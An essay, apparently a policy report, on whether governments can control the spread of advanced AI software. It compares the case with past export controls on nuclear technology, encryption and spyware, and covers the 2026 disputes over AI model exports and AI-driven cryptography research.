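# Can the spread of advanced AI software be controlled? The record of other dual-use technologies

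## What it would mean to control AI software

Dual-use technology has both civilian and military uses. Governments with such technology often try to keep it from rivals, chiefly through export controls, which legally require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Governments have applied these controls to nuclear equipment, rocket engines, computers and encryption programs. More recently, the United States has applied them to the chips used to train and run artificial intelligence (AI), and in 2025 and 2026 to some AI models. Many people in AI policy think governments cannot control access to advanced AI software, or can do so only with great difficulty. Whether they are right depends a good deal on which part of an AI system a government tries to control, and on what counts as success.

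### The parts of AI software

AI software consists of an AI system's training methods, code, data and model weights, but not the chips it runs on. A training method is a procedure for adjusting a program until it fits a set of examples. The code is that procedure written in a form a computer can execute, and the data are the examples. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone who has the weights and enough computing power, or compute, can run the model.

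Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model. The weights of a closed model stay on the developer's machines, and customers send questions and receive answers over the internet, often through a programming interface (API). According to Gomes (2026) in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, open weights matter because they let users run and alter the model without depending on the provider.

| Part | Can outsiders copy it? | Can the owner withdraw it? | Chips needed to use it |
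|---|---|---|---|
| Methods | Yes, by reading or hearing of them | No | Few to try an idea, many to prove it at scale |
| Code | Yes | Not once it is out | Few to many, depending on the task |
| Data | Yes, though the files are large | Not once they are out | Many, for training a large model |
| Weights | Yes | Not once they are out | An ordinary computer for small models, racks of servers for the largest |
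| Access through a service | There is no file to copy, only answers | Yes, at once | None of the user's own |

Methods are the hardest part of AI software to control. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that around half of the algorithmic innovations behind two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese DeepSeek-V3, took less compute to develop than eight Nvidia H100s, a common data-centre chip, can supply. Eight H100s are more than a household owns, but Scher knows of no method that can reliably detect so few. Proving that an idea works at the scale of a frontier model (one of the most capable at a given time) is harder, because many ideas that do well in small experiments fail in large ones, and large experiments need many chips.

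Owners can withdraw access to AI software only when people use it through a service. In June 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, switched off two new models worldwide after a US order on foreign access, as Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) recounts. The government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month, according to Miller (2026), in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. If people had already downloaded the models' weights, nobody could have switched off those copies. The leading US models are closed and the leading Chinese ones are downloadable, as the National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* points out, so the world's users already depend on both arrangements. Some of a model's abilities can be copied even from a closed service, because customers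 can train their own models on its answers, a practice known as distillation.

### The argument in five premises

The case for thinking control very difficult rests on five premises:

1. Copying AI software costs almost nothing.
2. Authorities cannot see it move.
3. Its civilian and military uses look alike.
4. Many parties can build it.
5. Nobody can undo a release.

If all five are true, the holder must stop every leak for as long as the software matters, because a single leak is enough for the other side to get it.

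A model with one trillion weights, stored at one byte each, is a one-terabyte file, or 8 × 10¹² bits. A one-gigabit-per-second link can transfer it in 8,000 seconds, about 2.2 hours, and a ten-gigabit link in 13 minutes. A portable drive can also hold it. But copying helps an outsider only if they can reach the file and run the model. If the developer caps outgoing traffic from the machines that hold the weights at ten megabits a second, the transfer takes nine days, which gives someone a chance to notice. Running the model takes at least thirteen H100 chips, because each has only 80 gigabytes of memory. Reaching the file may be easier than running it. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, compared AI companies with a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND. None met the third level, at which a company can probably stop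 criminal gangs and disloyal insiders. Levels four and five are meant for hostile states.

It is nearly true that authorities cannot see a file being transferred. Nuclear inspectors can check for missing material because uranium is conserved. As Acton explains in *On the Regulation of Dual-Use Nuclear Technology*, the uranium-235 that enters an enrichment plant must equal the amount that leaves as product and waste, so a shortfall suggests diversion. Copying a file leaves the original in place, so nothing is missing. But the whole argument holds only if authorities also cannot see what the recipient does afterwards. Large-scale training and use both occupy data centres, which have a physical footprint, and a service provider can see its own customers' traffic.

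*The GPT Dilemma* (Hickey 2024) makes the fullest case that civilian and military uses of AI look alike, covering four stages of a model's life. For inputs, the computers that model the climate can also run simulations for military planning. For capabilities, a model that helps with medical diagnosis can help with battlefield triage. In use, a system tuned for commercial logistics can manage military supply. Deployment depends on how much conversion costs and how long it takes, and general models make it cheap. Hickey finds compute the most promising input for telling the two uses apart, though still a difficult one. The similarity matters most to a government that wants to keep selling to civilians. A government willing to refuse all buyers doesn't need to tell them apart, but it gives up the civilian trade.

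The premise that many parties can build the software is, taken literally, false at the frontier. Belfield counts five to ten companies that international rules would have to reach, and Scher puts the number of researchers who matter at perhaps tens of thousands. But the argument can still hold if only one capable builder is outside the controls and willing to publish. The National Law Review reports that by mid-2026 US government evaluators put the best Chinese open-weight models about six to eight months behind the American frontier.

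A released model cannot be recalled once someone has a copy in a place where the owner's government has no power. How much this matters depends on how long the model stays valuable. Its weights do not improve unless the new holder trains them further, so a government that cares only about the newest capabilities may be able to tolerate the spread of older ones. But a government that fears a particular capability, such as help with building a biological weapon, still has to worry about an old model that has it.

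The claim that AI software cannot be controlled is too broad to judge true or false without specifying which part of the software it refers to. It is strongest for published methods and open weights, and weakest for a closed model whose owner protects the weights and sells only the model's outputs.

### How export control law treats software

Export control law was developed for physical goods, and how it applies to AI models is unsettled. The international standard comes largely from the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that agree on lists of arms and dual-use goods. The lists give technical specifications, and exporting an item that meets them requires a licence. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), algorithms, training data and models may fall under these lists as either software or technology, and each category has its own test.

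Software needs a licence if a list describes it by technical parameters, or if it is "specially designed or modified" for the development, production or use of a listed item. Technology means specific information necessary for developing, producing or using a product, and it needs a licence only if it is "required" for a listed item to reach the performance that got it listed. The definition of technology mentions models, along with blueprints, formulae and manuals. Mayer Brown notes that the word has been in the US version since at least 1996, well before AI models in the present sense.

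Suppose a firm trains a classifier on labelled sonar recordings so that a listed torpedo can pick out submarines. The labelled data and the finished weights have little other use, so both tests point towards a licence. The case for a licence is weaker for a general language model that also helps the torpedo's engineers, since they could build the weapon without it. SIPRI likewise concludes that basic learning algorithms have so many uses that in most cases they would fail the "required" test, even when the model they produce is subject to control. Arms makers often commission their own data sets, which makes the tests easier to apply because the purpose of data collected and labelled for a single use is clear. States differ in how strictly they read both tests.

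The law also generally exempts basic scientific research and anything in the public domain. A developer may therefore need a licence to send model weights privately to one foreign customer, but may not need one to post the same file publicly for the whole world. In January 2025, the United States wrote a rule for weights that covered only certain closed ones, according to *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US Commerce Department's export control office.

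Unlisted items can still need a licence under catch-all controls. These apply when an item is going to a nuclear, chemical or biological weapons programme, to missiles for delivering such weapons, or to a military user in a country under a United Nations arms embargo. They suit general-purpose software better than the lists do because they depend on the user rather than the item's specifications. However, they rely on the exporter knowing the customer, and the publisher of a downloadable file does not know who downloads it.

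Enforcement is also difficult. Intangible transfers, such as those by email, download or conversation, do not pass through customs, so authorities have to find violations through audits and digital forensics. Some researchers and companies do not realise that they are exporters. Remote use is even harder to classify. In three opinions between 2009 and 2014, the Bureau of Industry and Security treated using software on someone else's servers as not an export, provided no technology or source code was transferred. The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models took the opposite position, which Mayer Brown calls novel. A bill then before Congress would have granted the authority that the order treated as already in place.

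### Denial, delay and limits on scale

A control can succeed by denying the target a technology, delaying when the target gets it, or limiting how much of it the target gets. People who say that controls do not work often have only denial in mind. By that standard, nearly any control will look like a failure against a determined state, meaning a government that keeps funding a programme despite high and lasting costs.

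Delay is the hardest of the three to measure, because it requires an estimate of what would have happened without the control. A bomb programme that took fifteen years under embargo might have taken fourteen without it. Supply-side control tries to stop a programme by withholding technology rather than by changing a government's wish to have it. Governments also abandon programmes for their own reasons, and those cases are not evidence that supply-side control works. With AI, the baseline changes quickly. According to Stanford University figures cited by Gomes, the cost of running a model at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's system of 2022, fell more than 280-fold in under two years. Because any given capability gets cheaper to use, a delay that looks long at the frontier may matter little a few years later.

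Limits on scale matter more for AI than for most weapons. A country needs only a few nuclear warheads to deter an attack. Someone with thirteen chips and a stolen file of a model's weights can run one copy of the model, which is enough to study it or serve a small team. Using the model across an army or an economy takes data centres, so a control that fails to keep the weights from its target may still restrict what the target can do with them.

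### What makes a technology controllable

In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) use two properties to explain why states have managed to limit some dual-use technologies and not others. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical features, on whether military and civilian versions develop separately, on how states deploy them, and on how fast a civilian version can be converted into a military one. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology, which depends largely on its cost. Cheating is hard to detect when distinguishability is low, and high integration makes inspection dangerous because an inspector who comes to check one thing sees much else. Vaynman and Volpe tested this explanation on 24 armament technologies, which gave 29 cases because some changed category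 over time.

| Military use easy to tell apart? | Widely embedded? | Cases | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | 2: early satellites, long-range rockets since 1970 | Agreements, with various forms of monitoring |
| Yes | Yes | 16, among them warships and aircraft | Many agreements, with limited inspection or none |
| No | No | 6, among them nuclear and chemical technology | Agreements in three, through narrow bans or intrusive inspection |
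| No | Yes | 5: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, modern biotechnology, space technology since 1970 | Almost none |

Vaynman and Volpe call the last row the dead zone. The only agreement in it, the Biological Weapons Convention, has serious verification problems. Satellites show how a technology can move into it over time. In the 1960s American intelligence could tell a Soviet scientific satellite from an orbiting weapon, and the superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit without any inspections. By the late 1970s a spacecraft that could dock with a satellite to repair it could also wreck it, and conventional forces and businesses had come to rely on satellites. Three rounds of talks on anti-satellite weapons failed. Long-range missiles and space launchers, by contrast, became easy to tell apart once missiles sat in hardened silos and launchers had grown larger and stayed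 on open pads, and limits on missiles followed.

Vaynman and Volpe place AI in the dead zone and advise states to restrict behaviour instead of capabilities, though this means reacting only after harm is done. They are extrapolating to AI from a data set of 24 weapons and weapon platforms. It leaves out components and enabling technologies such as microprocessors and electricity, which are more like AI than a battleship is. Their theory also deals mainly with agreements, in which each side must check that the other is complying. A company that refuses to hand over its model weights doesn't need to inspect anyone. But if it wants to sell to some customers, it has to know who they are, and it again faces the problem of telling uses apart.

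Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, looks at what happens after a technology gets out, and divides its spread into four stages:

- Diffusion: new users gain access. Export controls, computer security, monitoring and sabotage can limit it.
- Adoption: users put the technology into production or wide use. Complexity limits it, as do weak organisations and the lack of tacit knowledge, the skill people learn by practice that documents and files do not carry.
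- Integration: users rebuild their existing systems around the technology. Poor governance can prevent this, and so can dependence on foreign parts or a lack of motive.
- Stabilization: other states respond, with arms control, new norms or other measures that contain the effects.

Montgomery's main example is a set of centrifuge designs that reached several countries, whose engineers then struggled with them for years. Montgomery concedes that the spread of digital technologies is much harder to stop, but argues that they meet the same barriers later. This argument concerns AI as an aid to nuclear programmes or to those who hunt for them, and extending it to controls on AI itself works better in some cases than in others. Adopting an open-weight model takes little tacit knowledge, since free tools will run a compressed version on a home computer, but training a frontier model takes skills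 that few people have. An army may download a model in an afternoon and still spend years fitting it into the way it plans and fights, a delay that export controls do not cause.

### The nuclear comparison

Much writing on AI control draws on nuclear history, and *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviewed 43 works that do. Critics of the analogy object that AI is a general-purpose technology while nuclear weapons are a narrow class of arms, that AI is digital and hard to detect, that private companies lead its development, and that experts disagree about its dangers. Acton's account of nuclear technology supports several of these objections. Nuclear technology began as a military project and later found peaceful uses, and governments have remained central to it. When Acton wrote, in the mid-2010s, only fifteen states ran plants for enriching uranium or separating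 plutonium.

In Vaynman and Volpe's scheme, AI differs from nuclear technology in how much inspections could reveal. Both are hard to sort into civilian and military, but states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections because a reactor hall reveals little about the rest of a country's forces. Inspecting AI systems could reveal a great deal about those forces. Chips are more like nuclear technology because they are physical, scarce and countable, as enriched uranium is, and Belfield bases the analogy on them.

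Hatz replies to the critics that a comparison can be useful without being close, because we learn something by finding out why a nuclear policy would fail for AI. That is a fair reason to study the cases, but not to copy the institutions. Acton's three strategies for holders of a new nuclear technology do apply easily to AI. A state can develop the technology and deny it to others, as with closed weights that no outsider may use; develop it and sell it under conditions, as with supervised paid access; or abstain and urge others to abstain, as with the halt to frontier research that Scher studies.

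### Positions on AI

Four views recur in the debate, and some people hold more than one. Gomes argues that no single government can control the software, because open-weight models are already abroad and can be copied across borders. By 2025 the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Most of them are far from the frontier, so the number shows how hard a recall would be but is little evidence of whether a new frontier model could be kept closed.

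Others would control the hardware instead of the software. Belfield notes that many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies in the world, whereas each dual-use item on the nuclear suppliers' control list has between six and 59 manufacturers. Winter-Levy (2024) reports in *The AI Export Dilemma* that Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI would go further and offer access to chips and weights in exchange for safety and security commitments. Belfield acknowledges that the hardware approach assumes frontier AI will keep needing enormous amounts of compute, and that better algorithms or training spread across many sites would weaken it. Scher agrees that controlling only compute would leave a gap, because progress would continue through methods and data.

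A third group thinks delay alone justifies controls. Winter-Levy cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, as the clearest advocate of this view. If AI will transform military power within a few years, even a short lead could be decisive, and a control that holds for eighteen months has succeeded. People who expect AI to spread slowly, as electricity did, see little value in the same eighteen months. The two sides can agree on every fact about past controls and still disagree about policy, because they value the delay differently.

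The last view is that controls backfire. Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a research institute, argued that the United States would probably lose its lead if it imposed export controls on models. The investor Marc Andreessen and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, made related arguments for open release, though Andreessen's firm and Meta had a commercial interest in the outcome. Proponents cite American controls on commercial satellites, which may have helped foreign rivals grow, and Britain's old ban on exporting textile machinery. Gomes adds that restriction drives users towards unsupervised channels, citing a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using forbidden AI tools. But the survey is about office workers ignoring company rules. A government trying to acquire a frontier model faces much higher barriers, and the survey cannot show whether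 controls would push it to build its own.

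## US export controls on encryption software

Encryption software scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key, a secret number, can read it. It is the closest precedent for AI software because anyone can copy it, and banks and armies use it in much the same form. The United States restricted its export for about fifty years and dropped most of the restrictions in 2000. The controls failed to keep strong encryption from anyone who really wanted it, but for much of the 1990s they helped keep it out of the products that ordinary people bought, so the usual verdict that they failed is only partly right.

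### Encryption as a munition

After the Second World War, nearly all buyers of encryption equipment were military, and the US government classed all of it as munitions, whatever its purpose. Diffie and Landau (2000) trace what followed in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*. Whitfield Diffie helped invent public-key cryptography, and at the time of the paper he and Susan Landau both worked for Sun Microsystems, a computer maker that stood to gain from looser rules.

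The munitions label mattered because the State Department licensed munitions one sale at a time, and the exporter had to name the product and the final customer. Approval took weeks or months, often longer than a company allows for buying even a major computer system. Software makers also sold through resellers, who might not know the buyers' names or want to share them. The Commerce Department, which licensed dual-use goods, had to consider whether foreign suppliers would make the sale if it refused a license. The law on munitions did not require this, so officials could block an export even if the buyer could get the same thing elsewhere.

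As civilian demand grew, the government tried to separate military from civilian encryption by strength. This never worked well, because a system strong enough to protect a billion-dollar bank transfer is also strong enough to protect a top-secret message.

The military lost its near-monopoly on encryption in the 1970s. Researchers at IBM developed the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1977 for its own unclassified but sensitive data. Meanwhile, academics invented public-key cryptography, which lets two people who have never exchanged a secret communicate securely over an open line. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the US government, tried to slow this work. According to the National Academies' *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), an NSA employee unofficially warned a professional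 society of engineers that a talk by Stanford researchers could violate export law. The Stanford group consulted the university's lawyers and gave the talk anyway. The NSA also imposed a secrecy order on a Wisconsin professor's patent application.

The NSA hoped that a committee of the American Council on Education would recommend legal limits on cryptographic research, but the committee proposed only that authors voluntarily send their papers to the agency. Diffie and Landau call the attempt to control research a dramatic failure. The government soon found, however, that it could still control cryptographic products, and did so for about two decades.

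### Key length

If a cipher has no flaw to exploit, an attacker has to guess the key. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, so each extra bit doubles the number of keys to try. The table gives the time to try every key at a billion guesses a second. On average, the attacker succeeds in half that time.

| Key length | Where it appears in the history | Time to try every key |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | Limit for easy export from 1992 | 18 minutes |
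| 56 bits | DES; freer export from 1998 | 2.3 years |
| 64 bits | Wassenaar limit for uncontrolled mass-market products, 1998 | 585 years |
| 80 bits | Clipper, a US government standard with a built-in trapdoor | 38 million years |
| 128 bits | What users had come to expect by the late 1990s | 10²² years |

A million such computers could try every 56-bit key in 72 seconds. Trying every 128-bit key would take them about 10¹⁶ years, far longer than the age of the universe. Exportable keys were therefore far weaker than 128-bit keys, although the longer keys took almost no extra computing power to use.

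The 40-bit limit came from a 1992 deal between the NSA, the Commerce Department and RSA Data Security, a leading maker of encryption software. Products that used either of two approved RSA algorithms, with keys of at most 40 bits, got streamlined export approval. Keys this short were poor protection for product plans or personnel files. Diffie and Landau estimate that a personal computer of the time could try them all in about a month, which implies about 400,000 guesses a second.

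But even 40-bit encryption could cause trouble for an intelligence agency. Interception equipment has only a fraction of a second to select which messages to record. If few people encrypt, encrypted messages stand out and the agency can record them, but if many people do, it can no longer pick out the interesting ones and its disks fill up. The NSA therefore cared about who had the best ciphers, but it also wanted to limit how much of the world's traffic was encrypted, which in discussions of AI would be called limiting scale.

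### PGP, printed code and Bernstein

In June 1991 Philip Zimmermann, a programmer with no background in cryptography, released an email encryption program called Pretty Good Privacy (PGP). Its keys were far longer than the export rules allowed, and copies soon reached other countries over the internet. A federal grand jury in San Jose investigated the matter for more than a year. The case ended in 1996 without charges or an explanation.

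Diffie and Landau think the explanation may be a book in which MIT Press had published PGP's source code, in a typeface that scanners could read easily. The government did not challenge the implied claim that the First Amendment protected the book. Officially, source code needed a licence in electronic form, but the government stopped short of saying the same about paper. In 1997 Zimmermann's company took advantage of this by printing the code of a new version and sending the books abroad legally. Volunteers in Europe then scanned more than 6,000 pages to rebuild the program. The rule still made a great deal of tedious work for them, but they had to do it only once, because everyone else could copy the result.

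Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, challenged the distinction in court. He wanted to publish the code of a new encryption algorithm online and argued that having to get a licence first violated free speech. A federal district court agreed in 1996, and so did a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court in 1999. The appeals court then withdrew the panel's opinion so a larger group of judges could rehear the case. Before they did, the government changed its export rules and persuaded the court that there was nothing left to decide.

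The withdrawal left no binding appeals ruling in Bernstein on whether code is speech, and the Supreme Court never took up the question, although people sometimes cite the case as having settled it. The case would also be an imperfect precedent for model weights, because Bernstein's argument was about source code, which programmers read and write to exchange ideas. People don't read weights that way, though a developer could still argue that publishing them is scientific communication.

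PGP was an early example of a wider problem with the export rules, which were designed for finished products from a manufacturer the government could identify and hold responsible. But open-source programs came from loose groups of programmers in many countries, who shared the source code freely. If an American operating system left the country without encryption, foreign programmers could add it themselves. Many people who posted encryption code ignored the licence requirement.

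### How the controls ended

The government sought a compromise that would give businesses strong encryption while letting officials read encrypted messages. In 1993 it proposed Clipper, an 80-bit system in which federal agencies would hold copies of the keys. Few people bought it. In 1996 the National Academies published the findings of a panel of sixteen experts. Thirteen had security clearances, and many were former officials. The panel concluded that wider use of encryption would do more good than harm, and that companies should be able to export DES products easily. Opponents of the controls had expected it to back the government.

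The Clinton administration did not follow the advice. Late in 1996 it gave the Commerce Department authority over most encryption exports, but transferred State Department staff there to do the work, so many exporters expected little to change. It also allowed companies to export DES products in 1997 and 1998 if they promised to develop systems that let the authorities recover keys. The government abandoned this plan before the two years were up and relaxed the rules for 56-bit products in September 1998, but by then customers wanted 128-bit encryption.

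The United States also tried to persuade its allies to restrict encryption. In 1998 it got the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement to exempt mass-market encryption from controls only if its keys were no longer than 64 bits. But each member applied the control list in its own way, and some had never restricted encryption at all. Then a report for the European Parliament described ECHELON, a surveillance network run by the United States, Britain and other English-speaking countries. Many Europeans concluded that the network was spying on their companies, which gave their governments a new reason to want strong encryption.

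In 1999 a bill to loosen the controls passed all five of the House committees with jurisdiction over it. In September the administration avoided a change in the law by announcing that it would make similar changes itself. Under the rules of 14 January 2000, key length mattered much less. Companies could export retail products after a single technical review, which the government was supposed to finish in thirty days. Anyone could post open-source code online after notifying the Commerce Department. The European Union lifted controls among its members and close partners in June, and the United States made a similar change in July.

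The new rules let individuals have strong encryption but kept some control over the systems that mattered most to the NSA. Sales to foreign governments often still needed a licence, and equipment for protecting large communications networks did not count as retail. Diffie and Landau point out that national communications systems were the main target of American interception.

Diffie and Landau attribute the change mainly to the internet, which created commercial demand for encryption and made software harder to contain. The armed forces added to the pressure because they wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies had little reason to build strong security into products they could not export.

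### Counting foreign products

Industry had argued for years that the controls were pointless because foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. To support this, the security firm Trusted Information Systems began a survey in 1993, using product literature and contacts with suppliers. By December 1997 it had listed 656 foreign products. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University worked with the firm's successor to update the survey and found 805 hardware and software products from 35 countries outside the United States. At least 167 used strong algorithms. In 2016 Bruce Schneier, Kathleen Seidel and Saranya Vijayakumar did a new count, partly by asking readers of Schneier's blog for entries, and listed 865 products worldwide, 546 from outside the United States.

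These surveys are good evidence that a determined buyer could get strong encryption without American help, but weaker evidence about what most people used. They count a specialist program with a few hundred customers the same as a web browser with millions, and a list of products is little evidence of how well each one worked. The company behind the first survey also sold security software and wanted looser rules. Even in the 1999 figures, only about a fifth of the foreign products clearly used strong algorithms.

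### How much the controls delayed

Diffie and Landau opposed the controls but judge that they succeeded for forty of their fifty years. They worked largely because of the economics of the software industry. A typical American computer company made more than half its sales abroad, so it needed products it could export. It could make a stronger version for Americans, but a second version cost money, the two had to work together, and foreign customers would notice that theirs was worse. Security also works best when engineers design it in from the start, so foreign buyers could not easily add it later. As a result, many American companies left strong encryption out of their domestic versions too. Netscape, however, sold two versions of its browser in the mid-1990s, with 128-bit encryption for Americans and 40-bit for most foreigners.

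It is hard to say how much of the delay the controls caused, because Diffie and Landau list other obstacles. Encryption was difficult to build into communication systems, required heavy upfront spending, and brought little benefit until nearly everyone used it. They also concede that domestic demand was too weak to make separate versions worthwhile. Most consumers had little use for encryption before online shopping began in the mid-1990s. A reasonable estimate is that the controls delayed strong encryption in ordinary exported products by about five years, from around 1995 to 2000. People willing to install PGP faced almost no delay after 1991.

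The comparison with encryption suggests that controls on AI software work best on large companies with products to sell and reputations to protect, and much less well on hobbyists or on foreign governments that need only one copy. A company that releases open weights is in between, because the government can identify it before the release but cannot recall the file afterwards.

The controls also left security flaws that outlasted them. To sell abroad in the 1990s, companies built "export-grade" modes with deliberately weak keys into the software that protects web connections. Many programs still supported these modes fifteen years after the rules changed. The export limit for public-key encryption was 512 bits, which is much weaker than it sounds because attackers have faster methods than guessing keys. Diffie and Landau equate a public key of about 650 bits with an ordinary 64-bit key.

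In March 2015 researchers in France and elsewhere disclosed an attack called FREAK. An attacker who intercepted a connection could change the browser's opening message to request export-grade encryption. The server replied with a 512-bit key, which several browsers accepted because of a bug. The attacker could then break the key in hours for about $100 of rented computing. Many servers used the same weak key for long periods, so breaking it once exposed many connections. More than a third of the secure websites that browsers trusted were vulnerable.

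Two months later, David Adrian and colleagues described the Logjam attack in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (2015). Logjam exploited a flaw in the connection protocol, so it worked even when the browser had no bug. It forced the two sides to agree on a key using a 512-bit prime number. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on calculations for one prime and could then break each connection that used it in about a minute. About 82% of the vulnerable servers shared a single prime.

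Software makers share the blame, since they could have removed the old modes years earlier. But the modes existed only because of the export rules, and Americans were as exposed as anyone. A government that asked AI developers to ship weakened models abroad would run a similar risk if those models, or parts of them, ended up in systems at home.

### The dispute over AI and cryptography in 2026

By 2026 AI systems had become good enough at mathematics to find weaknesses in encryption, and the NSA again tried to slow research outside government. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used symmetric cipher. Neither attack affected systems in use. The findings that worried officials came later and remain secret.

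On 3 December the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to pause their cryptography research. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) says the agency had made the request some weeks earlier and wanted any further work confined to a small team working closely with the agency. The New York Times report relied on unnamed sources, and neither company had publicly confirmed it. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) says the companies had not broken the encryption in question but thought they plausibly could with enough compute. Some intelligence officials feared that China would steal the work. VandeHei could not establish whether every company had paused.

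The two companies responded on 5 December with a joint statement, published by Anthropic (2026). They said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the encryption that protects the internet. They had reported these to the government, restricted access to the findings and decided not to publish their methods. They saw no immediate threat to the public, and the weaknesses did not affect the official post-quantum standards, which are newer methods designed to withstand quantum computers. Both companies planned to move their own systems to those standards by mid-2027.

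Anthropic and OpenAI did not mention a pause, but they argued that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. The news agency AFP took this as a sign that testing was continuing (Khaleej Times, *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat*, 2026). The matter was still open the next day, when *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters story carried by the Hindustan Times, reported that the NSA was considering restrictions.

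The companies' argument came from Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT cryptographer and Turing Award winner. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that researchers should disclose dangerous findings carefully and give defenders time to act, but she objects to slowing the research itself. She argues that people trust an encryption system because many experts have tried and failed to break it, and that nobody can assume a mathematical discovery will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her view has also long been common among academic cryptographers.

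The best evidence for her position is that two companies found weaknesses separately within months. A third could presumably do the same. A pause would leave less for a spy to steal, but it would not stop a rival from making the discovery independently. Defenders may also show outsiders where to look by reacting. According to a timeline in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, by the blogger thezvi, Google and Mozilla announced on 3 December that they would move away from P-256, a common component of web encryption.

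Even so, the NSA has a better case for delay than it had in the 1990s. The government was then withholding a form of protection, and every year of delay left people less secure. In 2026 it wants to withhold a method of attack, which will lose most of its value once the world has changed its encryption. Keeping the method secret for two years could protect any system that switches in that time, though not messages that a foreign agency has already recorded and can decrypt later. The NSA also has only a few companies to persuade, because the research depends on frontier models and a lot of compute. If a rival needs an equally capable model to find the same weaknesses, the delay will last about as long as the American lead in AI.

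## Controls on hacking tools and spyware since 2013

Spyware gives someone remote access to a phone or computer without the owner's permission. Governments buy it to investigate crime and terrorism, and some use it against journalists and political opponents. As with encryption, governments first tried to control its spread through export licences. These did little to stop the trade, and the United States later penalised particular companies and people. The penalties badly hurt some of them, but governments can still buy spyware.

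### The 2013 entry on intrusion software

In December 2013 the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement added an entry on "intrusion software" to their list of dual-use goods. At the time, European companies such as FinFisher and Hacking Team were selling governments complete systems for breaking into phones and computers. The digital rights group EFF (2015) and its allies cited extensive evidence that exports of surveillance technology had helped repressive governments abuse human rights.

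Software must meet two tests to count as intrusion software. Its makers must have designed or modified it to avoid detection by monitoring tools, such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. It must also extract or change data, or make a program carry out instructions from outside.

As Anderson explains in *Considerations on Wassenaar Arrangement Control List Additions for Surveillance Technologies*, however, the entry covers the systems that generate, operate, deliver or communicate with intrusion software, and the technology for developing it, but not the software itself. The program that Hacking Team's customers planted on a victim's phone therefore needed no licence, but the server that communicated with it, the console from which officers operated it and the equipment that inserted it into a target's internet traffic all needed one.

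This made sense because antivirus firms and researchers constantly exchange samples of malicious software, but only an agency running a surveillance operation needs the command system. Anderson adds that many people know how to write intrusion software, so controlling the research would achieve little. People involved in the negotiations told the legal website Just Security that they had meant to control commercial surveillance systems, not the tools security researchers use. Wassenaar's usual exemptions for public software and basic research also applied, so the entry did not cover Metasploit, a popular toolkit for testing networks.

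### Objections from security researchers

Most of the trouble came from the control on technology. In May 2015 the Bureau of Industry and Security proposed rules to put the entry into US law (*Wassenaar Arrangement 2013 Plenary Agreements Implementation*, Federal Register, 2015). Under the proposal, "technology" included proprietary research on vulnerabilities and how to exploit them. Exports to every country except Canada would need a licence, and officials would normally refuse one for anything with a zero-day capability, meaning the ability to exploit a flaw unknown to the software's maker. The proposal also covered commercial products that companies use to test their own defences.

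Finding and fixing flaws often involves people in several countries. WorldECR's *Cyber surveillance* (2018) describes a case that critics put to the bureau, in which a researcher discovers a flaw in a foreign company's software but cannot warn the company until a licence arrives. Since exporting without a required licence can be a crime, researchers feared that the rule would criminalise ordinary defensive work. Because public information was exempt, a researcher could publish the flaw for everyone, including criminals, but might need permission to report it privately. The rules on model weights likewise exempt publication but can require a licence for private sharing.

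The proposal drew 264 comments. EFF and its allies accepted the purpose of the controls but wanted the bureau to narrow them. Anderson had read the same entry as not covering vulnerability research, which shows how much its effect depended on each government's interpretation. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2016), Commerce Secretary Penny Pritzker announced in early 2016 that the United States had asked the other members to drop the control on technology for developing intrusion software.

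The other members agreed only to smaller changes. A Wassenaar Arrangement presentation on list changes up to 2016 shows narrower wording, with "command and control" replacing operating or communicating with intrusion software. In December 2017 the members exempted technology exchanged to report vulnerabilities or respond to cyberattacks. The United States put the revised entry into its rules in 2021, eight years after the original agreement. According to the law firm WSGR, the new rule aimed to stop exports to certain countries of concern without hindering the response to security flaws. Few of the best-known spyware vendors were American, so the delay probably affected the spyware trade less than it affected researchers, who spent years unsure what the law would require.

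### The spyware market from 1992 to 2024

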